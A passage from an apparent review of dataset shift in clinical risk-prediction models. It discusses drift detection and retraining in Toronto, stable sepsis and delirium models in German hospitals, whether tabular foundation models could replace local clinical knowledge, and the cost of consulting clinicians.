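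Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. This is hard to believe, because the model's AUROC for the main groups of diagnoses ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, so without updates it would have been worse than guessing. A gain of about 0.04 would fit better with the rest of the study, where training on all seven hospitals added 0.04. They also seem to have chosen the best settings for updating on the same period in which they measured the gain. Updating probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

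Knowing the type of hospital helped in choosing training data. For community hospitals, training first on other community hospitals worked best, by a small margin, but adding more community data steadily worsened the model's performance at academic hospitals. The study doesn't otherwise show how much the clinical list contributed. The detector would have given the same alarms without it, and no comparison team interpreted the alarms without clinical help.

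Some clinical models remain useful without correction. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury across about 370,000 cases at two German hospitals. The AUROCs did not differ significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic as they had in Michigan. The predicted risks for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the observed rates, but this had no measurable effect on the models' usefulness for decisions.

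Before training, clinicians listed inputs to remove. Some usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, and others are unrelated tests that only high-risk patients receive. Making this list took the same kind of knowledge about test ordering that was needed in the lactate example. Removing these inputs may be one reason the models stayed stable, but Cabanillas Silva and colleagues didn't report a version that kept them, so we can't tell.

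### Would a large enough model make this unnecessary?

Some participants at the 2023 roundtable expected foundation models to do so. Jeong and colleagues record three replies, which have aged differently.

The first reply was that hospitals had not widely adopted such models for tables and time series. Foundation models for tables in general have developed quickly since then. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) cites TabPFN, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and a paper on using such models to predict survival. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) evaluates several of them for estimating the effects of treatments and other causes. The reply is therefore weak now, at least as a claim about which models exist.

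But TabPFN was trained on artificial tables. It is very good at finding patterns in a new table, but its training didn't teach it what lactate is. Given Hospital A's records, it would associate a lactate test with a high risk of sepsis, just as a simpler model would. The participants had in mind a model closer to Foresight (2024), which was trained on the timelines of real patients. Jeong and colleagues describe a different obstacle for models like that. Hospitals find it hard to pool their records because of privacy rules, conflicting incentives and a lack of common data standards.

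The second reply was that new drugs and diseases keep appearing. COVID-19 is the obvious example, but it affected existing models unevenly. It accounted for many of the shifts that Ji and colleagues found in insurance claims, set off the Toronto detector for about a month, and did not visibly harm the rankings in the two German hospitals. Pretraining on records up to 2019 would have covered other viral pneumonias, which might have helped, but it could not have covered how hospitals would respond to COVID-19, for example by cancelling planned operations.

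General-purpose models can now search the web, so they can retrieve information on how a drug approved last month works. But Hospital B may never publish which patients it gives the drug to.

The third reply, that clinical guidelines change, has held up best. More pretraining can't reveal which of Dutta and colleagues' three definitions of sepsis a hospital uses, because the same records fit all of them. The model has to be given that information, either by a person or through the hospital's written policy. Even the policy may not be enough, since coded heart attacks in Bonn fell although the written rules didn't change.

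Large models can probably supply published clinical knowledge. KnoBo already used a language model to draw its list of findings from PubMed, and any strong model in late 2026 can state that metformin treats diabetes. Models are much less likely to have information about a particular hospital, such as the arrival of a new analyser in March or a backlog in clinical coding. Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of knowledge. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* cites work on causal foundation models that use a partly known causal diagram.

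A good test of the objection would resemble Nestor and colleagues' study. Researchers would pretrain a model on records up to a certain date, freeze it, and test it on patients seen after a change with a known cause. They would then repeat the test with the cause stated in the model's instructions. If the model did no better, the participants who believe scale is enough would have a strong case.

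### Limits of expert advice

Local knowledge has to come from people who are busy with patients. Nestor and colleagues' groups covered 181 measurements at one hospital, and Nastl and Hardt's intensive-care data had 7,491 inputs. Asking a doctor about each of those inputs for two minutes would take about 250 hours. Participants at the 2023 symposium said that clinicians outside academic hospitals have little incentive to do such work. Language models can shorten the list of questions, but staff still have to answer the ones about their own hospital's practices.

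Developers also tend to consult clinicians late, a habit that Jeong and colleagues suggest rethinking. Participants at another table at the same event recommended interviewing clinicians before building anything. Removing the inputs that the German clinicians listed took little work before training, whereas removing them from a model already in use would require retraining and retesting it.

Some causes of shift can't be listed in advance because nobody foresees them. Subasri and colleagues could include COVID-19 in the Toronto list, next to three laboratory tests, because they did their analysis in 2022. A team writing such a list in 2019 would almost certainly have left the pandemic out. The detector flagged April 2020 without the list, using only the predicted risks, but it took someone who had lived through that month in Ontario to connect the alarm with the first wave and the lockdown.
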